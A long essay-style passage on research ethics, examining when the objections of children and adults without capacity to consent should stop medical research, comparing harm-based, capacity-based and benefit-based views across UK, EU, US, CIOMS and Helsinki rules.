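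The argument from harm and the argument from supererogation differ over a child who is unwilling but not upset. Suppose a researcher asks a ten-year-old for a nasal swab and she says, "No thanks, I want to finish my game." Her refusal stands under the argument from supererogation, whatever her reason. The argument from harm gives little support for honoring it, because there is little to protect her from. Wendler and Shah's rule covers all children, including her, but their rationale hardly applies to her. According to Kantin, the bioethicist Steven Joffe thinks that a child's reason for not wanting to take part should affect whether her refusal is honored.

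Anyone who argues from harm also has to explain why an objection matters. The rules already let researchers cause a child minor pain in non-beneficial research, such as a needle prick, so nonmaleficence cannot forbid all discomfort. Part of the answer is that an objection can reveal a fear that the board could not foresee, as it can under the English rule. Kantin counts a strong fear of needles as a reason not to enroll a child in a study that uses them, even if most children would tolerate it. Holding the child down for the procedure would also add a harm that the board did not count.

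Wendler's 2006 paper extends the rule to research that might benefit the child. He accepts that researchers may waive assent when a study offers an important medical benefit that is unavailable elsewhere, but he argues that they should always respect a child's *sustained* dissent, as opposed to a passing complaint. Avoiding harm seems insufficient by itself to support such a firm rule, because a child who stays out of a trial of an effective drug may suffer much more from her disease than she would have from the injections.

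For the mother's blood draw, the argument from harm is that the needle frightens her and the draw will not benefit her. It is the simpler of the two arguments because it requires no comparison with a competent adult and no theory of duty.

### Asking a child whether she minds

A rule that only requires researchers to respect dissent does not protect a child who keeps quiet. Kantin proposes a remedy for children who can form and express opinions about taking part but cannot understand enough to choose autonomously. She agrees with Wendler and Shah that researchers should not offer these children a choice about whether to take part. But she argues that nonmaleficence also requires researchers to obtain *affirmation of non-dissent*, meaning that the child confirms she does not object.

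Suppose an eight-year-old named Dora is about to give a blood sample for a study that will not benefit her. Her father has told her to be brave, and she sits still and looks at the floor. If the nurse only has to respect dissent, she can go ahead, since Dora hasn't dissented. Under Kantin's proposal, the nurse first has to tell Dora what will happen and ask whether she minds. If Dora whispers that she hates needles, the nurse stops before any harm is done. If Dora shrugs and says it's fine, the nurse may go ahead, even if Dora could not explain what the study is about. If Dora says nothing, the nurse cannot go ahead yet.

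Kantin allows anticipatory dissent, so a child can object to what she expects as well as to what she is feeling. This matters for Dora because collecting the sample takes a few seconds, and an objection during it would come too late.

Although the sample depends on Dora's answer, the nurse asks only whether she minds a needle, and Dora can answer that if she knows how she feels about needles. Deciding whether to join a study would require her to weigh a sore arm against the value of the research to strangers, which she may not be able to do. The nurse also avoids promising Dora a choice that the adults may not honor. Kantin points out that if parents can override a child's choice, it is unclear that she ever had one, and that telling her she had a choice and then ignoring it would undermine her trust.

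Researchers can still involve Dora even if they deny her the larger choice. Wendler and Shah themselves suggested giving children like her an age-appropriate explanation and letting them make small decisions, such as which task to do first or which elevator to take.

The proposal still depends on how the nurse asks. Many eight-year-olds will agree if she says, "You don't mind, do you?", especially if their father is watching. Kantin's proposal concerns children, but the nurse could also ask the mother, who could probably say whether she minds a needle. If a woman no longer speaks and cannot answer, the nurse could look for a sign of willingness, such as an arm held out, which is close to what Black and colleagues already call assent. If there is no such sign, the nurse has to rely on noticing objections.

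### The Oviedo Convention and "deliberate objection"

The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (1997) allows research on a person who cannot consent only if that person does not object. The convention's 2005 *Additional Protocol* repeats the condition. Waligora and colleagues read both treaties as expressing the distress-based model.

The Protocol's wording supports this argument. It requires those who authorize research on a child to give her opinion more weight as she grows older and more mature. The condition on objection comes immediately afterwards and has no such scale. The drafters evidently could have made the force of an objection depend on maturity too, but they did not.

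The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the Protocol makes this slightly less clear by saying that researchers must evaluate the attitude of infants and very young children "taking account of their age and maturity." That could mean that a young child's objection counts for less, or only that it takes more care to recognize. The second reading better fits the rest of the report, which says that objections may be non-verbal, that the caregiver's opinion should help researchers interpret them, and that in non-beneficial research the person's wish "is always decisive." The Council of Europe's earlier report on the Convention also calls the person's wish decisive, but it does not mention non-verbal objections or the caregiver's opinion.

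Both reports give two reasons for the rule. The first is respect for the person's autonomy and dignity, even if the law considers her incapable of consenting. The second is that the burden of the research must remain acceptable to her at all times, which is close to Wendler and Shah's argument from harm. The report on the Protocol lists a blood sample as an example of minimal burden but warns that even this may be too much for some participants.

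The treaties go further than the argument from supererogation, because their condition also applies to research that might benefit the participant directly. The Protocol also forbids discrimination against a person for objecting, particularly in her medical care. But it covers only physical interventions and those that put a person's psychological health at risk, so the mother's objection to a stranger taking notes in the corner might not count under the Protocol, though it does under the English Act.

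The term "deliberate objection" comes from the 2002 *International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research Involving Human Subjects*, which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) prepared with the World Health Organization and replaced in 2016. As Waligora and colleagues quote them, the guidelines recognize that a child too immature to give "knowing agreement" may still object deliberately, by showing that she dislikes what the researchers want to do or won't go along with it. The investigator should generally respect such an objection, but the parents may overrule the child if the research promises a therapeutic benefit and there is no alternative therapy. The CIOMS guidelines could therefore allow parents to keep the four-year-old who fights the injection in the drug trial, even though her objection could keep her out under the Oviedo rules.

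CIOMS distinguished deliberate objection from the behavior of an infant, who is likely to cry or pull away at almost anything. A three-year-old who lets the nurse measure her height but hides her hands from the needle is objecting to the needle in particular.

For Kantin, by contrast, dissent is genuine when, roughly, the child would not be unhappy if she were not taking part in the research. A one-year-old who cries all day may therefore not be dissenting when she cries during a procedure. But a baby who is calm until the needle goes in, and then screams, seems to be dissenting by Kantin's test, while CIOMS would attribute the scream to her being a baby. The difference matters for research with infants because few studies that involve taking their blood could continue if every cry at a needle counted as an objection. The report on the Protocol gives the example of taking blood from newborns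 to find out how much oxygen premature babies need.

The CIOMS distinction is practical but hard to justify by distress alone. The baby's pain may be as bad as the three-year-old's, so if researchers respect objections to avoid harm, they may have as much reason to stop for the baby. The distinction makes more sense if they are also respecting a preference, because the three-year-old plainly has one about the needle and the baby may not.

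## The view that only a participant who understands the study can validly object

On the capacity-based model, neither the baby who screams at the needle nor the mother who pulls her arm away has refused to take part in research, because refusing is a decision and neither of them understands enough to make it. Their distress still matters, but someone else decides how much weight to give it.

### Why understanding might matter

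Researchers accept a competent adult's refusal even when they think it foolish, and the usual explanation is that the choice belongs to him. Defenders of the capacity-based model can add that a choice belongs to a person only if it responds to what he was offered. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. Mill thought that if there is no time to warn the man, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

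Suppose the mother pulls her arm away because she thinks the nurse is trying to steal her watch. If the nurse puts the needle down, she is honoring the mother's refusal to let her take the watch. The mother hasn't refused to give blood, because nobody has been able to make her understand that they are asking for it.

Most objections don't rest on such a plain mistake. The mother may simply hate needles, but then she would pull away from any needle, whether it held a vaccine or a poison, so pulling away can't be a judgment about this study. If a competent donor jerks her arm back and says "sorry, carry on", the nurse goes by her words because they express her decision. The mother can't put a decision into words, so on this view her daughter should speak for her, and a reflex should not override the daughter's considered judgment.

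Defenders also argue from consistency. If the mother held out her arm, nobody would count it as consent, because she doesn't understand the study. They argue that her lack of understanding should also matter when she pulls the arm away. A mistaken no may do her less harm than a mistaken yes, but only where refusing is the safer option. In medical treatment, many ethicists would require more capacity to refuse a life-saving operation than to accept it.

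The daughter also knows more than her mother. She can read the information sheet, ask about bruising, and remember that her mother nursed a sister through Alzheimer's and gave money to research for years afterwards. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished *experiential* interests, in how life feels, from *critical* interests, in living well by one's own standards. The needle harms the mother's experiential interests for a minute, but helping to study the disease may serve a critical interest that she can no longer recognize. Dworkin was writing about dementia care, so applying his distinction to a blood sample extends it, but it gives the daughter a reason beyond her own opinion to weigh against her mother's flinch.

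The strongest version of the model takes distress into account. The daughter may decide that her mother would hate to be held down, or the nurse may see that the needle terrifies her, and either would be a good reason to stop. Unlike the distress-based model, however, this one requires somebody to judge that the distress is bad enough. A small protest may therefore not be enough, and the mother cannot settle the matter herself.

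### Trials of medicines in the UK and the EU

UK law on drug trials comes close to this model. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*, a legal representative, usually a relative, gives consent for an adult who can't. The researchers must give the participant information suited to his understanding. If a participant who can form an opinion and assess that information refuses to take part or asks to leave, his "explicit wish" is "considered by the investigator," the person responsible for the trial at that site.

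The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the participant only has to assess the information that the researchers gave him, which they should already have simplified. A man who can't follow how a trial assigns treatments at random may still understand that a tablet could help his memory or upset his stomach, and decide that he would rather not take it. The word "explicit" is a bigger obstacle, because a clenched jaw might not count as an explicit objection.

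But a man who passes the test gains very little. Understanding gives an objection authority on the capacity-based model, but the Regulations only require the investigator to consider the objection. An investigator who thinks carefully about the man's refusal and then carries on has complied with this condition, which doesn't require him to record his reasons.

The other conditions treat distress as a harm. Researchers must design the trial to minimize pain, discomfort and fear, define in advance how much distress is acceptable, and monitor it constantly. The representative can withdraw the participant at any time. So if the people monitoring a man respond to his misery, he may still leave the trial because of it, even though his refusal has no legal force.

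A major reform left this wording almost unchanged. Amendments to the Regulations took effect in all four UK nations on 28 April 2026, as the Health Research Authority confirms. In the sentence about adults' explicit wishes, they only changed "subject" to "participant." The matching sentence for children, which already referred to "a minor," did not change. The reform simplified consent for low-risk trials of approved medicines, but the law firm note Clyde & Co's *Consent in Clinical Trials; Changes in the Law* (2026) finds that the requirements for other trials are unchanged.

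The word "considered" came from the European Union's 2001 directive on clinical trials, and the UK's sentence on children follows the directive's article *Clinical trials on minors* almost word for word. The EU's current Clinical Trials Regulation (536/2014), which has applied since January 2022, keeps the same test of understanding but requires the investigator to *respect*, rather than just consider, the explicit wish of any minor or adult without capacity who passes it. It also lets countries require a minor's assent.

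The EU rule follows the capacity-based model almost exactly. A teenager who understands the trial and wants to leave must be allowed to. In the UK, if she is too young to consent for herself, the investigator only has to consider her wish. Neither rule covers the objection of a child who cannot assess the information, however hard she resists.

### One man under two regimes

Drug trials fall outside the Mental Capacity Act, so in England a person's objection can have different effects in two studies at the same clinic. Shepherd (2016) points out in *Research involving adults lacking capacity to consent* that one research program may include both kinds of study, such as an observational stage followed by a drug trial, with the same staff and participants.

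Suppose that Frank, who has dementia, joins a program like this. In the first year, researchers want to scan his brain to see how the disease progresses. In the second, they want to find out whether a daily tablet slows it. Frank lacks the capacity to consent to either study, and he refuses both.

| | The scan | The tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether he joins | The researcher, after asking his wife for advice | His wife, whose consent represents his "presumed will" |
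| What the researchers must tell him | The Act sets no specific requirement | The trial, its risks and its benefits, as far as he can understand them |
| What he must do to object | Appear to object | Express an explicit wish, and be able to assess the information |
| What follows | The scan stops | The investigator considers his wish |
| Risk allowed | Negligible, if the study offers him no benefit | Less than the expected benefit of the medicine, or none |

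When Frank plants his feet and shakes his head at the scanner, the radiographer takes him back to his wife. Nobody has to find out what he understands, because any sign of objection is enough to stop the scan.

A year later, a nurse offers him the tablet and he pushes the cup away. This may not be an explicit wish, and if he can't assess what the nurse told him about the trial, the investigator has no specific duty even to consider it. If he instead says, "You told me it might make me sick. I'm eighty-three. Leave me be," he has expressed an explicit wish and assessed the information fairly well. The investigator must consider that wish, but the wife's consent still stands unless she revokes it. The condition doesn't cover whether the nurse may try again at supper, though other law still limits what she may do to get the tablet into him.

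Refusing a tablet is different from refusing a scan, so it helps to compare the same procedure in both studies. Suppose the drug trial also uses scans to measure whether the tablet is working, and Frank plants his feet in front of the same machine. The any-sign rule no longer applies because the scan is now part of a drug trial, although nothing about Frank or the scanner has changed.

The difference is hard to defend on the grounds that Frank might benefit from the drug trial, because the scan won't benefit him in either study. Shepherd notes that the medicine trial rules require more justification in this respect, since there must be grounds to expect that the drug will benefit the participant more than it endangers him, or that it carries no risk. But the Act's any-sign rule also covers research that might benefit a participant, provided it isn't testing a medicine. If Frank kept falling,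 he could veto his part in a trial of an exercise program, but not in a trial of a drug with the same purpose.

History better explains why the Act and the medicine trial rules treat objections differently. Shepherd describes consent by a representative as a landmark shift, because in English common law nobody could consent to treatment on behalf of an adult who lacked capacity. The Act kept to that tradition for research and gave relatives only an advisory role, so there is no consent to weigh against a participant's objection. The medicine trial rules, which implemented a European directive, let a representative give consent that could count against the participant's objection. Shepherd argues that uncertainty about the two regimes makes researchers and ethics committees more inclined to exclude people without capacity altogether.

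If Frank refused to join this drug trial while he still had capacity, the Regulations bar him from it permanently, even if his wife consents and he now opens his mouth for the tablet. The capacity-based model would recommend the same, since he understood what he was refusing. If he agreed to join before losing capacity, the rules still treat him as someone who has consented, and the duty to consider the wishes of incapacitated adults does not apply to him. He may leave by revoking his consent, but the conditions don't specify whether a man who no longer understands the trial can do that. A generous investigator would accept "leave me be" as revocation, but a strict one might not.

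If an emergency leaves no time to meet the usual conditions on a representative's consent, the investigator may go ahead under a procedure that an ethics committee has approved, but must still consider the participant's explicit refusal.

### Children in American research

Under the US rules for children, whether a refusal counts also depends on the child's ability, but the relevant ability is to assent. The ethics board must make sure that researchers have adequate arrangements for seeking assent from the children it judges capable of giving it. The board considers the children's ages, maturity and psychological state, and may judge all the children in a study together or each one separately.

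If the board finds children capable of assenting, researchers can't enroll them without their affirmative agreement unless the exception for direct benefit or another waiver applies. Assent is not required from children whose capability is so limited that "they cannot reasonably be consulted." That standard is lower than decision-making capacity, since a child may be worth consulting about a blood test long before she can weigh its risks against its value to science.

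Under federal rules, a child who says nothing can have more protection than a younger child who refuses. Suppose a board reviews a non-beneficial study that needs one blood sample from each child. It decides that children aged seven and over are capable of assent and that younger children can't reasonably be consulted. If a seven-year-old girl says nothing, the nurse can't take her blood, because the girl hasn't affirmatively agreed. Her six-year-old brother then shouts "no" and crawls under the chair, but the nurse may still take his blood, since his parents' permission is enough and no separate federal rule makes his refusal count.

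The board could prevent this by assessing each child, or by requiring researchers to stop for any child who resists. The nurse could also decide not to drag a boy out from under a chair for a blood sample. But the regulations don't require the board or the nurse to do any of this.

The national commission that first recommended assent also proposed that a child's objection be binding unless the research offered an important direct benefit unavailable elsewhere. The 1983 regulations kept the exception for benefit and attached it to assent, but left out the separate sentence on objection, so children too young to assent did not get the protection the commission had proposed.

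### Adults in American research

The federal rules don't require assent from adults without capacity, so they set no threshold for it. They accept consent from a "legally authorized representative" and mostly let state law determine who that is. A board may include assent or a right to object among its additional safeguards, but it doesn't have to.

A ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old could therefore understand a study equally well and have different rights in it. If a board thinks the ten-year-old is capable of assent, it must normally ensure that researchers obtain it. The federal rules give the eighty-year-old no such right, even if she can clearly explain why she doesn't want to take part. The capacity-based model would not recommend this difference either, because it at least gives people with enough understanding a say.

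In 1998, President Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission issued a report on research involving people whose mental disorders may affect their decision-making capacity. It recommended that researchers heed any participant's objection "in all circumstances," though they could later ask, without pressure, whether the person had changed her mind. The government never made this a regulation.

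Some states go further than the federal rules. California's Health and Safety Code allows a surrogate to consent to certain medical experiments if the person is unable to consent and "does not express dissent or resistance to participation." The law doesn't require the person to understand what she is resisting. It covers only experiments related to the participant's cognitive impairment, lack of capacity, or serious or life-threatening condition, so a dementia study could qualify.

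In California, if the mother waved the nurse away before her daughter signed the form, the daughter could not consent for her. The law is less clear about what happens if the mother sits quietly while her daughter signs but pulls her arm away a week later, because this restriction governs when researchers may obtain consent and doesn't specify how a later objection affects consent they already have. It would be odd, though, if a gesture that could prevent the daughter from consenting had no effect after she signed.

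### The Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki is the best-known international statement of research ethics. Paragraph 29 of the 2013 version ends, "The potential subject's dissent should be respected." Read alone, this sentence could easily be taken as a general rule that protects everyone, including the boy under the chair.

The sentence before it concerns only a potential subject who can't give informed consent but "is able to give assent," and requires the physician to seek that assent in addition to the representative's consent. "The potential subject" in the next sentence most naturally refers to that person. Paragraph 28, which covers everyone who can't consent, doesn't mention dissent. So on the closer reading, the Declaration protects the objections only of people who are able to assent.

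The broader reading has some support. The sentence contains no test of ability, and the drafters could easily have written "such a subject's dissent." In the Declaration's preamble, they also ask readers to apply each paragraph in light of the others, and several protect the dignity and welfare of all participants. But anyone who favors the broader reading must explain why the drafters put a rule for all participants at the end of a paragraph that covers only some of them.

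The two readings differ most if assent requires understanding the study's purpose and the right to say no, as in the NIH wording, because the closer reading then leaves out many of the people most likely to resist. They hardly differ if a nonverbal sign of willingness is enough, as Black and colleagues propose for people with dementia, since most people who can object can then also assent.

The 2024 revision kept the sentence but changed "subject" to "participant," as it did throughout. Both paragraphs now also tell the physician, when seeking the representative's consent, to consider any preferences and values the potential participant has expressed. In paragraph 28, this applies even to people who can't assent. So under the revised Declaration, it seems that researchers should respect the dissent of a person who can assent, but need only consider the preferences of a person who can't.

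The revision also puts more weight on including vulnerable people. *DoH2013 vs DoH2024* (Reiter, 2024) compares the two texts. The 2013 version permits research with a vulnerable group only if it can't be done with a group that is not vulnerable. The 2024 version also permits it when excluding the group would perpetuate or worsen its disparities. If researchers follow this advice, they will enroll more people who may later resist, so the unclear sentence about dissent will apply more often.

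Both texts also refer to a *potential* participant, so strictly speaking they protect a person who refuses to join, but don't address someone who joined without objecting and now wants to leave. It would be hard to defend honoring only the first objection, but readers have to infer that themselves.

Until April 2026, UK medicine trials had to follow the Declaration's principles as they stood in 1996, before the association added the sentence on dissent. The amended rules removed the date and now require trials to follow the principles except where doing so would break the rules themselves. Respecting Frank's refusal of the tablet also meets the rules' requirement to consider it, so the investigator can comply with both the rules and the Declaration. One can therefore reasonably argue that if Frank is able to assent, UK law now requires the investigator to respect his refusal to join the trial.

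This argument is untested and has weak points. The Declaration says that assent "must" be sought but that dissent "should" be respected, and a court might not regard the sentence on dissent as one of the Declaration's principles. The medicines regulator's guidance, *Declaration of Helsinki and Clinical Trial Regulations alignment*, discusses possible conflicts over placebos, urgent safety measures and treatment after a trial, but not over dissent. It also allows sponsors to depart from the Declaration if strict adherence would undermine "operational feasibility" and they document why. A sponsor that was losing participants might use that phrase to justify a departure. The Declaration forbids national rules from reducing its protections, but it has no power to enforce this.

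### Criticisms and replies

The model may require people to understand the wrong thing. The mother is objecting to a needle in her arm, not to a research protocol, and she understands needles well enough to do that. Writing about care in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that people with Alzheimer's can go on *valuing* things, in the sense of thinking them good or right and not merely wanting them, after they have lost the ability to plan or to see their lives as a whole. Others can help them act on those values. A woman who won't let a stranger undress her may be defending her modesty, which she can do without knowing what a clinical trial is.

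Defenders can reply that a flinch doesn't express a value, and some flinches don't. They can also concede that the mother can validly refuse a procedure but can't withdraw from the study. The nurse would then put the needle down, but the daughter would still decide whether her mother stayed in the study for the photograph sessions. This position is sensible, but it gives up most of what made the capacity-based model distinctive, because nearly all the hard cases involve a particular procedure that somebody doesn't want.

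A second difficulty is that the mother's refusal could lack authority without anyone else having the authority to proceed. Nobody may take a sleeping stranger's blood for research on the grounds that he hasn't validly refused. Mill's bridge example doesn't justify taking the mother's blood either, because the passer-by grabs the man for the man's own sake, while the nurse wants the blood for other people's sake.

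The best reply appeals to critical interests. If the mother cared about Alzheimer's research for most of her life, the sample may be a small part of the life she wanted, and her daughter can consent on that basis. But this requires real evidence of what the mother cared about, which many families don't have. The UK rules treat every representative's consent as the participant's presumed will, whether or not anybody knows what he would have wanted. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has also argued against Dworkin that people with dementia may no longer have the interests they once had, and that their present experience deserves protection. In support of her view, it is not obvious why a woman should endure a frightening needle to stay true to a commitment she has forgotten.

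The model also lets whoever assesses understanding decide whether a refusal counts. If the investigator finds that Frank can't assess the information, his refusal counts as behavior rather than a valid objection. The investigator may want Frank in the trial and has little reason to test a participant who swallows the tablet without complaint, so in practice a refusal may be what prompts the test. An independent assessor who examined Frank before anyone knew his answer would remove much of this problem. But the UK's conditions for incapacitated adults don't require one, and Frank's understanding could change by the following week anyway.

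The familiar complaint that any threshold will be arbitrary, as it is for the brother and sister at the blood test, carries little weight by itself. Many other rules, such as laws on voting and driving, also draw arbitrary lines that people tolerate.

The trouble with requiring participants to understand the study is how much they lose if they don't. A sixteen-year-old who can't vote loses one vote among millions, but the boy under the chair loses his only means of keeping the needle out of his arm.

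Some critics, such as the pediatrician Paul Baines, think assent has no proper role. In *Assent for Children's Participation in Research Is Incoherent and Wrong* (2011), he argued, in essence, that if a child understands a study well enough to decide about it, researchers should ask for her consent. If she doesn't, he argued, the decision belongs to her parents and shouldn't depend on the agreement of someone unable to make it.

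This is a serious problem for the American rules, which make a child's agreement necessary without treating it as a decision she is competent to make. One reply is that assent has other purposes, such as showing the child respect or revealing a fear nobody knew about. These are good reasons to ask her, but not all of them explain why her answer should be decisive.

Another reply is that understanding comes in degrees. A nine-year-old may understand the needle and the sore arm but not the science, and under a rule that recognizes only full competence or none, what she does understand would not count. This reply seems right, and it gives her a fair claim to a say over the needle. But it supports seeking assent most strongly when that is closest to simply asking her whether she minds.

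Baines's argument also doesn't affect the case of the boy under the chair. We can see that he doesn't want the needle without a theory of assent. Even if he can't make a decision about research, it doesn't follow that his parents may have him held down for it.

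## The view that expected benefit can outweigh an objection

The boy under the chair loses nothing if the nurse puts the needle away. Suppose instead that a six-year-old named Maya has leukemia that has come back after standard treatment. A trial is testing a promising new drug, given as a weekly injection in the thigh, that she can't get anywhere else. Her parents have agreed, but when the nurse uncaps the needle, Maya kicks and screams "no."

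If the drug were already on the market, few people would hesitate to give it to Maya over her objection. The nurse would try numbing cream and a cartoon, and if those failed, Maya's father would hold her on his lap for the injection. Parents routinely override refusals like this in ordinary care. Defenders of the direct-benefit exception see no reason why Maya should go without the drug because it is still in a trial. Her cancer is the same, the needle hurts just as much, and her parents have the same duty to look after her.

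Maya objects to the needle, but she has no opinion about dying of leukemia at seven and can't weigh one against the other. The arguments from supererogation and harm, which support honoring a child's refusal of a nasal swab, are also much weaker in her case.

A similar argument applies to adults. In 2002, CIOMS held that people with a serious illness such as cancer who can't consent because of a mental disorder should not miss out on promising experimental drugs, particularly when no equally good treatment is available. CIOMS was discussing access to research in general, but giving these people an absolute veto could also keep them from getting such drugs. A man with psychosis might refuse a cancer drug because he thinks the nurses are poisoning him, and he could die of the cancer as a result.

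Some systems reject this reasoning. According to the Council of Europe's *Guide to children’s participation in decisions about their health*, research can't go ahead if a child explicitly objects, even if her parents have authorized it. England's Mental Capacity Act allows only a narrower exception, for acts intended to prevent harm or pain.

### What the exception requires

The US rules for children (*45 CFR § 46.408*, 2015) allow expected benefit to outweigh an objection, as do the CIOMS guidelines of 2002 and the 2016 guidelines that replaced them, which include *Research Involving Vulnerable Persons and Groups*. Largent and colleagues accept a version of this exception for adults. All of these require a benefit to the participant herself that she can't get outside the study, or at least one for which she has no good alternative. They differ over how strong the evidence has to be and who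 may decide.

| | Benefit | Alternatives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules, children | A prospect of direct benefit, important to health or well-being | The benefit is available only in the research | The ethics board, with a parent's permission |
| CIOMS 2002, children | Promise of therapeutic benefit | No treatment outside research and no acceptable alternative | A parent, plus the review committees if the child is older |
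| CIOMS 2002, adults | The intervention is intended to be therapeutic | No reasonable medical alternative | Not specified, but local law must permit it |
| CIOMS 2016, children | A clear prospect of clinical benefit | No treatment outside research, and the study is the best medical option | The treating physician and the parent or representative |
| CIOMS 2016, adults | A significant benefit demonstrated in earlier research | No treatment outside research, and the study is the best medical option | The treating physician and the representative |
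| Largent and colleagues, adults | A prospect of direct benefit | The benefit is available only in the research | Not specified |

An American board makes its finding when it reviews the protocol, before anyone has met Maya, so it can't take account of how badly she reacts. The finding only makes her assent unnecessary. The nurse doesn't have to go ahead while Maya kicks, and her parents can still decide to stop.

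The board must also find that the expected benefit justifies the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as favorable as the available alternatives offer. A new drug that works about as well as an existing one could meet both requirements, but the exception shouldn't apply to it, because the child could get much the same benefit without joining a trial.

The 2002 guideline on children says that researchers must respect a child's refusal, and the exception for expected benefit appears only in the commentary. Parents may use this exception to overrule a refusal, particularly if the child is very young or immature. If the child is older and closer to being able to consent, the investigator should first get specific approval from the review committees.

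CIOMS raised the standard of evidence in its 2016 guidelines. Suppose a drug has cured mice and shrunk tumors in three of the first twenty patients to take it. An American review board might accept these results as evidence of a prospect of benefit for Maya, and they arguably show "promise" in the sense of the 2002 guidelines. They would hardly be enough to overrule an adult's objection under the 2016 guidelines.

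CIOMS also added that a researcher must refuse if parents press him to continue for the parents' own sake and he believes that continuing isn't in the child's best clinical interest. But the new passage on objection leaves out the committees' approval for older children. That is a loss, because a committee has less at stake in the outcome than a desperate parent or an enthusiastic doctor.

Largent and colleagues mention the exception in one sentence, as something possible "in narrow circumstances." They advise researchers to set their standards for assent and dissent in advance, so a team that wanted to rely on the exception would have to specify in the protocol how much evidence it needs and who decides.

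### When the surrogate agrees and the participant keeps objecting

Suppose the mother joins a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that nurses give as a monthly infusion. Her daughter has consented. The mother tugs at the tube and says, "Take it off."

Largent and colleagues would have the nurse first find out what is wrong. The tape may itch, or the daughter may know that her mother hates sitting with her back to a door. But they warn that this is "not license to cajole," so the nurse can't keep coaxing until the mother gives in. If the mother still objects, her objection should normally prevail. If nobody can tell what she wants, they would typically leave her out of the study, even if her daughter consents.

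One reason to give weight to a sustained objection is respect for the person. Largent and colleagues think a person without capacity should still decide what happens to her as far as her remaining abilities allow. Surrogates also often guess wrong about what the person would want. If a woman keeps pulling at a tube, for example, the daughter who consented for her learns something she didn't know when she signed the form. A sustained objection is also better evidence than a first flinch, because by then the nurse has dealt with simpler sources of discomfort, such as the tape or the chair.

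But Largent and colleagues also report that a majority of older Americans would give their surrogate some or complete leeway. If the mother once told her daughter, "You decide, whatever I say by then," honoring her objection would go against her own instructions. Instructions that clear are a good argument for overriding the objection. A general willingness to trust one's daughter is weaker evidence, since people who express it probably aren't imagining being held down every month. Surrogates may also misunderstand the trial. CIOMS warned in 2002 that a relative may agree in the hope of a cure, and that some relatives are not primarily concerned with the patient's welfare.

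Overriding an adult's objection is usually harder to justify than overriding a child's. Dalpé and colleagues compare the UN conventions on the rights of children and of people with disabilities. The children's convention emphasizes protecting children while they develop, and defers to parents. The disability convention calls for support so that adults can act on their own will and preferences, and mentions best interests only in connection with children. Maya's parents can hope that she will thank them when she is twenty, but the mother is unlikely ever to approve of the infusions. Dalpé and colleagues also write that adults with advanced disease are less likely to benefit directly from research.

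A 40-year-old who is delirious with a brain infection and tries to pull out his drip may recover in two weeks and be glad that the doctors carried on. His case is closer to Maya's than to the mother's, so age isn't really what matters.

Virginia has a much broader exception for people like the mother. Under the Code of Virginia's *Informed consent* section, nobody may force a person into research, even with a surrogate's consent, if the investigator knows that she protests. But under the next sentence, giving experimental therapy to someone with an incurable neurodegenerative disease that progressively damages cognition "shall not constitute the use of force" if a surrogate has consented. The mother therefore apparently could not stop an experimental infusion by protesting, although a man with a brain injury could.

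The Virginia provision requires the treatment to be therapeutic, but it doesn't require evidence that the treatment works or that the mother can't get it elsewhere. The daughter may not consent to anything she knows is contrary to her mother's religious beliefs or basic values. This gives the mother some protection, but her dislike of a drip probably doesn't count as a basic value. The provision applies however small the expected benefit is, so it is hard to defend as an exception based on benefit.

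### One trial, four procedures

Even if benefit can justify giving Maya the drug, it may not justify everything else in the trial. Suppose the protocol has four procedures:

1. Every week, a nurse injects the drug.
2. Before each injection, the nurse takes a little blood to check that Maya's liver can tolerate another dose.
3. After a month, doctors sample her bone marrow to see whether the leukemia is retreating, and the researchers keep some extra marrow for a genetic study.
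4. After two months, the researchers do a lumbar puncture, in which they draw fluid from around the spinal cord through a needle in the lower back. They want to know how much of the drug gets there, and the result won't affect Maya's treatment.

The ethicist Charles Weijer uses the term *component analysis* for judging the parts of a trial separately. A simple way to apply this to objection is to ask whether a doctor who could prescribe the drug and cared only about Maya would do the same thing to her.

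The injection is the clearest candidate for the exception because the doctor would give it. She would also do the blood test. No careful doctor would give the drug without it, so whatever justifies the injection also justifies the test, even though the test doesn't treat anything. The American rules group monitoring that is likely to contribute to a child's well-being with procedures that offer direct benefit when they set limits on risk, but their exception to assent doesn't mention monitoring. Read literally, the exception might cover the drug but not the test that makes the drug safe, which can't be the intention.

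The doctor would sample the marrow but wouldn't take extra. If the researchers want a second needle on another day, Maya's expected benefit gives them no reason to override her objection. If they draw slightly more through the same needle while she is sedated, she won't notice the difference, and her objection to the needle hardly applies to the extra marrow. They would still have to justify taking it as non-beneficial research, and if it left her sorer, they should do without it.

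The lumbar puncture fails the test. Litton (2008), in *Non-Beneficial Pediatric Research and the Best Interests Standard*, notes that researchers often put children through blood draws, biopsies and X-rays only to learn about a disease or look for therapies. A board would probably class the lumbar puncture as more than minimal risk. If so, the risk cap in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit* would apply to it separately from the drug. Both parents would normally have to agree to it, while one parent's permission can be enough for the drug. The drug's promise doesn't relax any of these conditions, and if Maya refuses the lumbar puncture, the exception doesn't justify continuing.

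CIOMS's 2016 guidelines for children also require committees to add up the risks of all procedures that offer no benefit. Otherwise researchers could include ten low-risk procedures in a trial of a promising drug and defend each as trivial.

The parents' authority has a similar limit. They may overrule Maya in ordinary care because they are acting for her sake. In 2001, Maryland's highest court went much further, declaring that parents have no legal authority to enroll their children in non-beneficial research. Litton reports that most commentators disagree, and that banning all such research would greatly slow improvements in children's medicine. But even if the court was wrong, it doesn't follow that parents' authority over Maya's treatment lets them have her held down for something that isn't treatment.

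A sponsor could try to avoid the problem by giving the drug only to children who also have the lumbar puncture. Maya's parents would then have to accept or refuse both, and accepting both might still be good for her. But all the benefit would come from the drug, and only the sponsor's decision would keep her from having it alone. The board can prevent this by making the lumbar puncture optional. The researchers could also wait until her doctors need a lumbar puncture anyway, as they often do in treating leukemia, and collect a little fluid then.

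### How much an uncertain benefit can justify

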